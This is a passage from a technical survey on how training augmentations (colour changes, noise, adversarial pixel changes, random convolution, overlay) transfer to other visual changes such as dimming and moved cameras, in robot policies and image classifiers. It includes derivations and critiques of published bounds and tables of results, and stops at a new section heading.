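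They tested a version of this result on a simulated robot, using a network built to mirror its action whenever the image is mirrored. Mirroring the action is correct for stacking one block on another but wrong for sorting, where the red cube always goes left and the yellow triangle right. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the theory predicts a success rate of at most 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured success rates followed this limit closely.

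Third, the change may produce images that never occur in the task, as random recolouring often does. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that building symmetry to such a change into a network may help it learn, but doing so can also hurt. In another of Wang and colleagues' sorting tasks, where shades of grey marked the left and right sides of the workspace, the mirroring network succeeded 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary network.

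Huang and colleagues calculate the cost of a softer requirement, a training penalty on disagreement between two camera views. Their policy predicts both the robot's actions and the next camera image. The robot-frame actions should agree between views, but the predicted images should not. Let u₁ and u₂ be the correct outputs for the two views, y₁ and y₂ the network's outputs, and k the strength of the penalty. Training minimises

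½(y₁ − u₁)² + ½(y₂ − u₂)² + k(y₁ − y₂)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to y₁ and y₂ to zero and subtracting one equation from the other gives

y₁ − y₂ = (u₁ − u₂) / (1 + 4k).

The penalty does no harm when the correct outputs are equal, but it shrinks the difference between the predicted outputs when the correct ones differ. With k = 2, only a ninth of the difference (0.111) should remain, and in a small network trained to test the formula, 0.116 remained. The same penalty on camera-frame target positions that should be 5 cm apart would leave them about 0.6 cm apart, with each one wrong by 2.2 cm.

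This is a good reason to choose carefully where to require invariance. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) requires it in the process that generates the actions. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) requires it in a compact internal description of the movement rather than in features that summarise the whole scene.

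### A bound based on features

Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, take a more general approach. They set an upper limit on how much reward a fixed policy can lose when the test environment differs from the training environment. The key quantity is the feature distance ϱ, the most by which the visual change can alter the encoder's features for any state:

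‖features of the changed image − features of the original image‖ ≤ ϱ.

Their main assumption is smoothness. A small change in the features can cause at most a proportional change in the action, and the same holds for the effect of the image on the features, of the action on the reward, and of the state and action on the next state. Rewards must also be bounded. The test environment may have slightly different starting states, by at most ε, and slightly different physics, by at most ζ. The limit is then

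lost reward ≤ L_r L_π ϱ Σγᵗ + λε Σγᵗνᵗ + λζ Σγᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1),

where each sum runs over the time steps t of an episode and γ is the discount on later rewards. L_π limits how fast the action changes with the features, and L_r how fast the reward changes with the action. λ limits how much a difference in state can affect the reward, and ν limits how much such a difference can grow in one step. A fuller version, which compares the test result with the average over a finite number of training episodes, adds two terms that shrink as the episodes increase.

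The first term matters most for purely visual changes. If the features move by at most ϱ, the action moves by at most L_π ϱ, so the reward at each step falls by at most L_r L_π ϱ. Summing these per-step bounds with discounting gives the first term. Training on family A can therefore tighten the bound for family B if it reduces the feature distance that B causes. We can't determine from the formula whether training on A does this, but anyone with a simulator can check by rendering the same states with and without B and comparing the features.

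A small feature distance is enough to keep the first term of the upper limit on the loss small, but a policy can also do well with a large distance if it ignores the features that changed. The limit therefore doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the loss can be small only if the feature distance is small.

The proof also has a gap because it compares the two actions at each step as if the robot were in the same state both times. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly different state, and the errors can build up. Including this drift adds another term, which has the same form as the one for altered physics but replaces ζ with L_a L_π ϱ, where L_a limits how fast the next state changes with the action. If ν is 1.1, an early error can grow 117-fold over 50 steps. A smaller feature distance still tightens the corrected limit, but that limit may be far too loose to be useful.

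Smoothness is also doubtful for robot arms, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a gripper catches the rim of a cup or knocks it over. Lyu and colleagues accept that their theory fails when abrupt changes cannot be usefully bounded, though they consider such changes uncommon.

The theory allows changes in camera pose, but a moved camera makes a small feature distance hard to achieve. If a pinhole camera moves 5 cm left, the object looks the same as if it had moved 5 cm right, and only the surroundings look different. An encoder that keeps its features nearly constant when the camera moves must therefore use the surroundings to distinguish the two cases. Otherwise it will give nearly the same features to objects 5 cm apart, and the policy will lack the information it needs to reach for the right place. Dimming doesn't create this conflict, because a dark image of an object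 in one place doesn't look like a bright image of it in another.

In the formula, moving an object affects ε, the difference in starting states, but not ϱ. Making the features less sensitive to the object's position would remove information the policy needs.

Lyu and colleagues tested the theory only on colour changes and video backgrounds, using simulated bodies that walk, stand, balance a pole or spin an object. They compared up to six training methods by replaying the same movements with and without the visual change. The features and actions of policies trained with methods known to generalise well usually changed less.

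The standing task was an exception. DrQ, a method that uses simple augmentation, had smaller feature distances than two stronger methods under changed colours and hard video backgrounds, but its actions changed more. Feature distances are hard to compare between networks because their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would leave the policy's behaviour unchanged but raise ϱ tenfold. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the change in actions may be a better measure.

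### A bound based on actions

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents SCPL, a method that includes a penalty for choosing different actions on original and altered images. The argument for this penalty assumes that the training and test environments differ only in what the policy sees. Running the policy on altered images is then like running a second policy in the original environment. If the two policies nearly always choose the same actions, they should earn nearly the same reward.

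Let α be the largest difference between their action probabilities in any state (the total variation distance), and let A be the most by which any single action can be better or worse than the policy's average choice. Their theorem states that

lost reward ≤ 2Aγα² / (1 − γ)².

This can't be right as written. Suppose that at every step the right action leads to a state with reward 1 and the wrong action leads to a state with reward 0. With γ = 0.99, a perfect policy earns 100 in total. A policy that errs 0.1% of the time loses about 0.1, but the formula's maximum is only about 0.02. The proof counts losses only after the two policies have disagreed once, so it omits the loss from the first disagreement.

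The two lemmas that Sun and colleagues use in the proof do give a valid limit:

lost reward ≤ 2Aα / (1 − γ).

In the example, this allows a loss of about 0.2. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) gives a limit of the same form, also proportional to α, taken from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). The basic argument still holds after the correction, but halving the disagreement only halves the limit, whereas under the printed theorem it would cut the limit to a quarter.

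The premise holds when the camera moves and actions are given in the robot's frame, because the scene and the effect of each action stay the same. It fails when an object moves, because the scene has changed. It also fails when the camera moves and actions are given in the camera's frame, because the same action values now move the arm somewhere else.

Satisfying the premise does not help much if the actions differ greatly. If a policy aims 5 cm to one side at nearly every step, its α is close to 1 and the limit is too large to rule anything out. SCPL's penalty would have to reduce that disagreement, but it compares original images only with recoloured ones and ones blended with photographs, and neither recolouring nor blending moves anything in the picture.

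Sun and colleagues tested new colours, textures, video backgrounds and, in a driving simulator, weather, but not moved cameras. In three sunset conditions, the SCPL agent drove about 40% as far as in the clear noon weather it had trained in. The strongest earlier method averaged less than 10% of its own noon distance. These figures compare methods, so they are not transfer scores. Some of the weather also made the road slippery, which breaks the premise that only the images change.

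### Predictions for each pair of families

The table below lists predictions from the geometry and the two-cue model, assuming robot-frame actions and a single scene camera. They give the direction of transfer but not its size. "None" means that the training does not address the cause of the failure.

| Trained on | Colours and textures | Distractors | Even dimming | Moved lamps | Moved camera | Moved object |
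|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and textures | – | Small gain | Gain | Small gain | None or loss | None |
| Distractors | Small gain | – | None | Small gain | None or loss | None |
| Even dimming | Small gain | None | – | Small gain | None | None |
| Moved lamps | Small gain | Small gain | Gain | – | None or loss | None |
| Moved camera | None | None | None | None or loss | – | Gain or loss |
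| Moved object | None | None | None | None | None or loss | – |

Transfer may be stronger in one direction than the other. Training on random colours should prepare a policy for dimming, because random colours include darker versions of the scene. Training on dimming should help less with new colours, because dimming never turns a red table blue. Moving a lamp also changes brightness, but it moves shadows too, which neither recolouring nor dimming does.

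Training on other visual changes may make a policy less robust to a moved camera because the policy stops using some cues. Training with moving lamps can shift a policy's reliance from shadows to positions in the image, as in the gripper example. Varied table textures could make the table edge harder to use as a landmark, and distractors could hide it. Training with moved cameras can in turn make a policy less robust to moved lamps, since it may increase reliance on shadows.

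Training with varied camera positions should help a policy handle new object positions if the policy learns to locate the object relative to the robot, but hurt if it learns to disregard positions in the image. Training on moved objects strengthens the fixed conversion from pixels to centimetres, so it should not help with a moved camera and may hurt. If actions are expressed in the camera's frame, however, training on moved objects should help when the camera moves sideways.

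The predictions for moved cameras are the most certain because they rest on geometry. If training with varied colours greatly improved success after the camera moved 5 cm or more, that would be strong evidence against them, unless the policy already steered by the gap between gripper and object or relied on a wrist camera. The predictions about transfer among colours, distractors and lighting are much less certain. The table predicts that training with distractors won't improve success in low light, but Ding and colleagues raised their robot's success in low light from 10% to 73% by covering parts of the training images, which is similar to adding distractors.

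## Training on pixel noise and worst-case pixel changes

The most detailed evidence on transfer among appearance changes comes from image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "dog". Researchers can train a classifier on many thousands of distorted pictures without a robot, so they have tested many combinations of training and test distortions. A moved camera can make a policy reach for the wrong place, but a classifier can't make that error because the correct label stays the same wherever the dog appears. So if training on pixel changes doesn't help a classifier with shifted pictures, it is unlikely to help a policy with a moved camera.

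### From one kind of noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate copy of ResNet-50, a standard network, on each of several distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and two kinds of noise. The pictures fell into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Each network consistently beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on, though the observers saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

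On the other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in others. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every distortion except one kind of noise. Accuracy on the missing kind was 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it directly. Baseline accuracy was close to guessing, so training on the other distortions produced at most about an eighth of the improvement that direct training did.

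Researchers still use these networks and the 83,000 human trials collected alongside them. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), for example, compares human and machine responses to the same distorted pictures.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found much more transfer between kinds of noise. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions to them at five strengths. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with Gaussian noise, which adds a usually small random amount to each pixel. They trained a third with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image operations, after removing the benchmark's corruptions from the mixture. The accuracies below are averaged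 over the five strengths.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise (grain that depends on brightness) | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 54% | 83% | 86% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 96% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |

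Here, training on a different noise raised accuracy by 29 points on impulse noise, which closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Differences in noise severity may explain much of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues. The ordinary network still recognised 54% of the pictures with impulse noise, whereas the noise in the earlier study left networks close to guessing. Geirhos and colleagues also turned pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so that test combined three changes.

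Noise training also reduced accuracy by 25 points under low contrast and 18 points under fog, compared with less than 3 points on unchanged photographs. The small loss under brightness changes was about the same as the loss on unchanged photographs, so it doesn't indicate reduced robustness. The contrast result matters for robots because uniform dimming lowers all pixel values by roughly the same proportion, which lowers contrast by that proportion too. A policy trained on noisy images might therefore do worse in dim light, unless its software first rescales the brightness of each image.

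### Broad and fine patterns

Yin and colleagues explain these gains and losses by spatial frequency. The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies). Let D be the corrupted image minus the original, and H(D) the high-frequency part of D. The fraction of the corruption that lies at high frequencies is then

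‖H(D)‖² / ‖D‖².

Fine patterns make up a large fraction of the change that random noise makes to an image, but a small fraction of the change from fog or contrast shifts. Photographs have most of their energy in broad patterns, so noise obscures the fine ones first. According to Yin and colleagues, a network trained on noise learns to ignore fine patterns and rely on broad ones, which makes it more vulnerable to corruptions that disturb broad patterns.

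Two of their experiments support this. In one, they put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network and trained it without added noise. Accuracy rose under noise and most kinds of blur but fell from 90% to 82% under fog and from 82% to 69% under low contrast, much as it had after noise training. In the other, they added noise of a fixed total size, limited to particular frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise contained only the broadest patterns, but the noise-trained network did far better with fine noise.

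The explanation failed when Yin and colleagues used it to design better training. They created "fog noise", random patterns with the same strength at each frequency as the fog corruption, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to broad wave patterns, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore broad patterns because these carry so much of a photograph's information. Another possible reason is that fog washes out the picture beneath it, while fog noise only adds a pattern on top.

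Training a network on images that match the frequencies of a change is therefore not enough to prepare it for that change. Using random smooth blotches in training images to imitate moving shadows needs to be tested with real or simulated lamps before anyone relies on it.

### Measuring how close two changes are

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, predict transfer from the features of a trained network rather than from frequencies. They start with an ordinary classifier and take the features φ(x) from its last hidden layer. The effect of an image change t is the average shift it causes in those features:

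f(t) = average over images x of [ φ(t(x)) − φ(x) ].

They then draw many samples a from the training augmentations and find the one whose effect comes closest to the average effect of the test corruption c:

distance = smallest value over a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖.

Only the closest sample matters because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A developer may therefore need to include a useful change in only a small share of the training images. Adding many unrelated changes also reduced accuracy only slightly, as long as the mixture included one similar to the test change.

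They tested the measure by training networks with all 512 combinations of nine image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a shorter distance went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly.)

Some robustness transfers between geometric and appearance changes. Training on shifts and other geometric operations reduced errors under motion blur, while training on colour operations did not. Mintun and colleagues note that their training method overlays several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like a blur. They also found that glass blur behaves more like noise than blur, probably because it shuffles nearby pixels at random. This fits Yin and colleagues' results, in which noise training helped greatly with glass blur but not with motion blur.

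The measure worked poorly for brightness and, when applied to AutoAugment, for fog. These exceptions are a problem for robotics because brightness and fog are among the corruptions most like a change in lighting. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much between photographs that the features they used may not represent it well.

Yin and colleagues' leave-one-out results also fit the idea that similarity matters. They trained networks on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on that one. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, with the closely related speckle noise still in the training set, while accuracy in fog rose by less than one point.

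If networks mainly learn to handle changes similar to those they were trained on, benchmark scores may overstate their general robustness. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, a larger counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, but equally hard for an ordinary network. Noise training lost most of its benefit on the new corruptions, whereas methods that mix many kinds of change kept more than half. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lowered the error rate by 8.8 percentage points on the old corruptions but only 1.1 on the new ones. AugMix, which blends several simple image operations, lowered it by 8.9 and 5.3 points. Combining AugMix with DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering the internal computations of an image-processing network, lowered it by 17.1 and 9.4 points.

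A robotics team could compute the same kind of distance in a simulator, using features from its own policy's encoder. Using a classifier's features instead would be risky, because a good classifier gives a mug similar features wherever it appears in the image. The distance could therefore be small even when a slight camera movement would make the robot miss the mug.

These experiments all use artificial corruptions. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) tested whether the benefits extend to naturally occurring differences. They collected 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects that the networks had learned from photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 63.9% of them wrong. Training with speckle noise lowered this only to 62.1%, while DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered it to 53.2%. Methods that reduced errors on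 artificial blur also tended to help with real blurry photographs.

None of the augmentation methods helped much with pictures of shopfronts from a new country. Error rates roughly doubled when networks trained on shops in North America were tested on shops in France, where the buildings and signs look different. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested improved robustness consistently.

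Most of these results come from convolutional networks trained on one dataset, whereas many current robot policies start from encoders trained on far more data. Mintun and colleagues also tested several networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra training data. These networks did about as well on the new corruptions as on the old ones, so robustness from sources other than augmentation may transfer more broadly.

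### Training against the worst pixel change

Random noise is rarely the most harmful change of its size. Adversarial training instead searches for small pixel changes that make the network fail and trains the network to withstand them. In its usual form, it minimises

average over images x of [ largest value over δ of loss( f(x + δ), y ) ],

where y is the right answer and δ is the pixel change. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. At each training step, the software works out which way to nudge every pixel to increase the loss, makes a small nudge, and repeats this several times without exceeding the limit. It then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the altered picture.

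In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise from 68% to 83%, but lowered it on unchanged photographs from 96% to 87% and in fog from 90% to 73%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network misclassified 68.6% of their renditions, compared with 63.9% for an ordinary network. Its error rate on photographs rose much more, from 7.9% to 25.1%, so the gap between its two error rates was the smallest of all the methods they compared. Ranking methods by that gap would mislead in the same way as COLOSSEUM's leaderboard.

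*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested whether networks that resist small pixel changes also resist rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. The tests used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the "worst" rows below, the researchers tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each picture and counted the network as correct only if it classified all 775 versions correctly.

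| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training on pixels | Training on random rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unchanged | 92.6% | 80.2% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotation and shift | 60.9% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst rotation and shift | 2.8% | 6.0% | 58.9% |
| MNIST, unchanged | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| MNIST, random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 88.0% | 99.4% |
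| MNIST, worst rotation and shift | 26.0% | 1.2% | 95.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the recovered share is −9% for random movements and 6% for the worst ones. On MNIST, it is −36% for the worst ones. Training directly on rotations and shifts helped greatly in the same tests, so the networks could learn to handle them. Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", or nearly independent. When they combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

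These results also show that frequency is a poor guide to geometric changes. Shifting an image by s pixels produces a difference image whose strength at frequency f is

2 |sin(π f s)| · |X(f)|,

where X(f) is the strength of the original at that frequency and the wave runs in the direction of the shift. For a small shift, the first factor grows roughly in proportion to f, while the strength of a typical photograph falls roughly in proportion to 1/f. The two trends nearly cancel, so the difference image has about the same strength at every frequency, just as random noise does. From its frequencies alone, one would expect noise-resistant networks to resist small shifts too. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy under random shifts was 10 points lower than the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and 5 points lower on MNIST.

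*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that robustness to small pixel changes can conflict with robustness to shifts and rotations. In its simplified classification problem, each picture has one strong feature that nearly reveals the answer and many weak features that each give a slight hint. Small changes to every pixel can cancel the weak hints, so a network that withstands such changes must rely on the strong feature. But a shift or rotation can move the strong feature and hide it among the weak ones, so a network that withstands movement must ignore the places where the strong feature might land and rely on the weak hints elsewhere. As with the gripper's two height cues, protecting against one change increases reliance on something that another change disrupts. Real pictures contain many strong features, so the conflict may be less severe in practice.

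How adversarial training measures the size of a pixel change also affects transfer. Kang and colleagues compared a limit on the change to each pixel with a limit on the total change across all pixels (the square root of the summed squares). Training with the total limit gave slightly lower accuracy against attacks that used the per-pixel limit, but higher accuracy against every other type they tested, including elastic warping. The total limit therefore seems a better default when the expected pixel changes are unknown, although neither limit is a substitute for geometric training.

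### Adversarial training in game-playing policies

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, ran similar tests on policies for Atari video games. These policies estimate the value of each possible action from the game image and choose the action with the highest value. Korkmaz compared ordinary training with two methods that protect this choice from small pixel changes. SA-DDQN adds a penalty when such a change could make a different action look better than the original choice. In simplified form, the penalty is

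largest value over s′ and a of [ Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*) ],

where Q is the estimated value, s′ is any image within the permitted pixel change, a* is the best action for the original image and a is any other action. RADIAL calculates an upper and a lower limit on each action's value under small pixel changes, and penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions.

The direct comparison covers two games, *BankHeist* and *Pong*. The percentages below show how much of its normal score the policy lost, where 100% means that it fell to the lowest possible score. Each is an average over ten runs.

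| Change to the game image | *BankHeist*: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | *Pong*: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 98% | under 1% | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Shift | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perspective change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
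| Compression artefacts | 98% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

In *BankHeist*, rotating the image by 1.4° or shifting it by one pixel along each axis eliminated nearly all of the score. In *Pong*, a rotation of 3° or a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other had a similar effect. A policy that steered only by the gap between ball and paddle should have coped with the shift, because shifting the image leaves that gap unchanged. The policy's failure suggests that it relied on their absolute positions in the image or could no longer recognise them.

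This table doesn't show that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training, as Korkmaz concludes. Nearly every policy collapsed, so adversarially trained policies had little room to do worse than ordinary ones. The largest difference, for blur in *BankHeist*, strongly favours SA-DDQN. The settings had been chosen in tests on ordinary policies, and milder ones would have made the comparison more informative.

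A second experiment gives better evidence for the conclusion. Korkmaz gradually varied brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, and over a wide range of settings the ordinary policies lost a smaller share of their scores than the adversarially trained ones. Adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made an adversarially trained policy collapse but barely affected an ordinary one. If these numbers are on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, as the other settings suggest, even adding 20 is a modest brightening. However, the losses are relative to each policy's own normal score, so they don't show directly which policy scored higher after the change.

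SA-DDQN's mathematical guarantee covers changes of at most one brightness step out of 255 per pixel, according to Korkmaz (2021) in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*. It therefore doesn't cover brightening the image by three steps. It also doesn't cover a one-pixel shift across the edge between a black area and a white one, which changes some pixels by all 255 steps.

To look for a frequency effect like the one in classifiers, Korkmaz (2021) also computed very small pixel changes that would make each policy choose a different action in *RoadRunner*, *BankHeist* and *Freeway*, then split those changes into broad and fine patterns. The changes for the adversarially trained policies contained more of the broad patterns. This fits the collapse under even brightening, which is the broadest possible pattern, and SA-DDQN's success with blur, which removes fine detail. It doesn't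 explain why RADIAL failed with blur in *BankHeist*.

In another test, Korkmaz blacked out one pixel at a time and measured how much worse the policy's chosen action became. To measure how widely the effects were spread across pixels, Korkmaz divided their sum by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, this ratio would be √k. In *Pong*, the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary policy and 1.95 for the adversarially trained one, equivalent to about 2,500 and about 4 equally important pixels. It was also lower for the adversarially trained policy in the other three games tested. A policy whose sensitivity is concentrated in a few pixels could be vulnerable to a small object that covered them, though blacking out single pixels doesn't test this directly.

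*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), a follow-up on the same four games, found that adversarial training moved the sensitive areas to other parts of the image rather than removing them. In *RoadRunner* and *Freeway*, the policy's sensitivity also varied more from moment to moment than it did after ordinary training. The study adds detail to the earlier findings but is not an independent check, since it comes from the same author and again uses SA-DDQN.

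Atari games are also a limited stand-in for a robot's surroundings. Shifting a game image only roughly imitates moving a camera, and adding a constant to every pixel resembles an exposure error more than a moved lamp. The lack of transfer to shifts and rotations is more worrying for robots, because an arm must also reach the right place to within about a centimetre. The brightness results are harder to extend to robots because they depend on how each policy's software scales its images and on how far the change exceeds anything in training.

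## Training on colours, textures and backgrounds in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train simulated robots by reinforcement learning often alter the training images, mostly by changing colours, textures or backgrounds without moving anything in the scene. Some of the tests also include new lighting or a moved camera, which gives evidence on whether this training carries over to those changes.

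### Random convolution and random overlay

Random convolution passes the image through a small filter with random weights. The new value of colour channel c at pixel p is

new(c, p) = sum over channels k and nearby pixels q of w(c, k, q − p) · old(k, q),

and the software keeps drawing new weights w during training. A plain red patch becomes a plain patch of some other colour, because every pixel inside it has the same neighbours. Wood grain and other fine patterns become sharper, fainter or differently coloured, while edges stay where they were to within the width of the filter.

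Random overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph:

new image = (1 − α) · training image + α · photograph.

Almuzairee and colleagues set α to 0.5. The photograph fills the picture with shapes unrelated to the task, so overlay resembles training with distractors, although a real distractor hides whatever is behind it. Overlay also changes brightness and contrast. The scene is half as bright where the photograph is black and looks washed out where it is white.

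Neither random convolution nor overlay closely reproduces the effect of moving a lamp. Random convolution applies the same weights across the whole image. Overlay brightens some areas more than others, but in patterns unrelated to the shapes of the objects. Random convolution is also a poor choice when colour identifies the target.

### How SVEA uses altered images

Altering every training image can severely impair reinforcement learning. In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) trained a simulated arm to push a cube to a mark. With DrQ, which shifts the training images by only a few pixels, the arm succeeded 76% of the time in the training scene. Adding random convolution reduced success in that scene to 13%.

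They trace the problem to how the critic learns. Its training target for each step includes an estimate of the reward that will follow from the next step. If the software alters the next image at random, the target changes at random too, and the errors spread from one step's target to another's.

Their method, SVEA, computes the targets from unaugmented images. It learns from recorded steps, each made up of an image, the action taken, the reward and the next image, and handles them as follows.

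1. A slowly updated copy of the critic estimates the future reward from the clean next image. Adding the reward just received gives the target.
2. The software makes an altered copy of the current image. The critic estimates the value of the recorded action twice, once from the clean image and once from the altered copy.
3. Training adjusts the critic and the shared encoder to bring both estimates closer to the target, by minimising ½(Q(clean) − target)² + ½(Q(altered) − target)².
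4. The actor trains on clean images only and, as usual, its errors do not change the encoder.

The "clean" images still include DrQ's small random shifts. The actor can benefit from the altered images only through the encoder. If the encoder gives the same features for a clean image and its altered copy, the actor chooses the same action for both. With SVEA and random convolution, the arm pushed the cube successfully 72% of the time in the training scene, nearly as often as with DrQ alone.

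Hansen and colleagues then compared random convolution with overlay on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They tested each policy with new colours and with moving video behind the robot. The table shows the average reward over the five tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Test | DrQ | SVEA with random convolution | SVEA with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 603 | 895 | 889 |
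| Video backgrounds | 578 | 687 | 848 |

Random convolution is close to direct training for new colours, and overlay is fairly close to direct training for video backgrounds. If we treat them as direct training, overlay recovered about 98% of the available gain on new colours, while random convolution recovered only about 40% of the gain on video backgrounds. Overlay probably transfers better because it changes colours as well as adding shapes, whereas random convolution adds no shapes. On the two walking-figure tasks, policies trained with random convolution scored lower than DrQ against video backgrounds, but the scores varied enough between training runs that this could be chance.

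Hansen and colleagues also tested the simulated arm in 25 scenes with random camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds.

| Task | DrQ, training scene | SVEA, training scene | DrQ, new scenes | SVEA, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a mark | 100% | 100% | 60% | 89% |
| Follow a moving mark | 100% | 100% | 69% | 96% |
| Push a cube to a mark | 76% | 72% | 26% | 48% |

SVEA did no better than DrQ in the training scene, so its gains in the new scenes reflect greater robustness. But the published success rates combine all four kinds of change, so the whole gain could have come from colours and backgrounds. The 89% success rate on reaching limits how much harm the moved cameras can have done. Either the moves were mild, or the policy had learned to steer by the gap between the gripper and the mark, which changes little when the camera moves.

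The type of encoder also made a large difference. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, DrQ's success at reaching in new scenes dropped from 60% to 14%. SVEA raised it to 71%. The gain from appearance training may therefore be much larger or smaller with a different encoder.

### Rotated and shifted images

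SVEA depends on the encoder giving the same features for clean and altered images. Almuzairee and colleagues found that this works much better for appearance changes than for geometric ones. Their benchmark, DMC-GB2, has six simulated control tasks and twelve tests. Six tests rotate the image, shift it or do both. The other six change colours, put video in the background or do both. Each change has an easy and a hard version.

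Rotating an image has the same effect as rolling the camera about its line of sight, except at the corners. The benchmark never shows the scene from a different position, so it covers only some of the ways a camera can move.

They trained several methods on a mixture of six alterations, choosing one at random for each image. Three were geometric (shifts of up to 16 pixels in an 84-pixel image, rotations of up to 180°, and both together), and three were appearance changes (random convolution, overlay, and both together). As a baseline, they trained plain DrQ with only its usual small shifts. The rewards below are averages over the six tasks and five training runs.

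| Method | Images for the actor | Images for the critic | Rotations and shifts | Colours and videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | Clean | Clean | 184 | 322 |
| DrQ with all images altered | Altered | Altered, including the next image | 217 | 246 |
| SVEA | Clean | Clean and altered | 232 | 527 |
| SADA | Clean and altered | Clean and altered | 690 | 658 |
| SADA without altered images for the critic | Clean and altered | Clean | 655 | 432 |

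SVEA gained 205 points over DrQ on colours and videos but only 48 on rotations and shifts, even though half of its alterations were geometric. Almuzairee and colleagues give two reasons. Rotating an image changes the encoder's features, and SVEA's actor never trains on the changed features. The critic can also learn to handle altered images in its own layers, after the encoder, which doesn't help the actor. This second problem can also arise with appearance changes, which may be why SADA beat SVEA on those too.

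SADA, their solution, trains the actor on altered images directly. The actor chooses an action from the altered image, but the critic scores that action using the clean one:

actor's objective: maximise Q( f(clean image), π( f(altered image) ) ),

where f is the encoder, π the actor and Q the critic's estimate. The actor also trains on clean images in the usual way. The critic trains as in SVEA, with clean targets. Mixing in clean images was important for both networks. Replacing all the actor's inputs with altered ones lowered the reward on rotations and shifts from 690 to 410, and doing the same to the critic, including its targets, lowered it to 358.

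### Can an encoder learn to ignore rotation?

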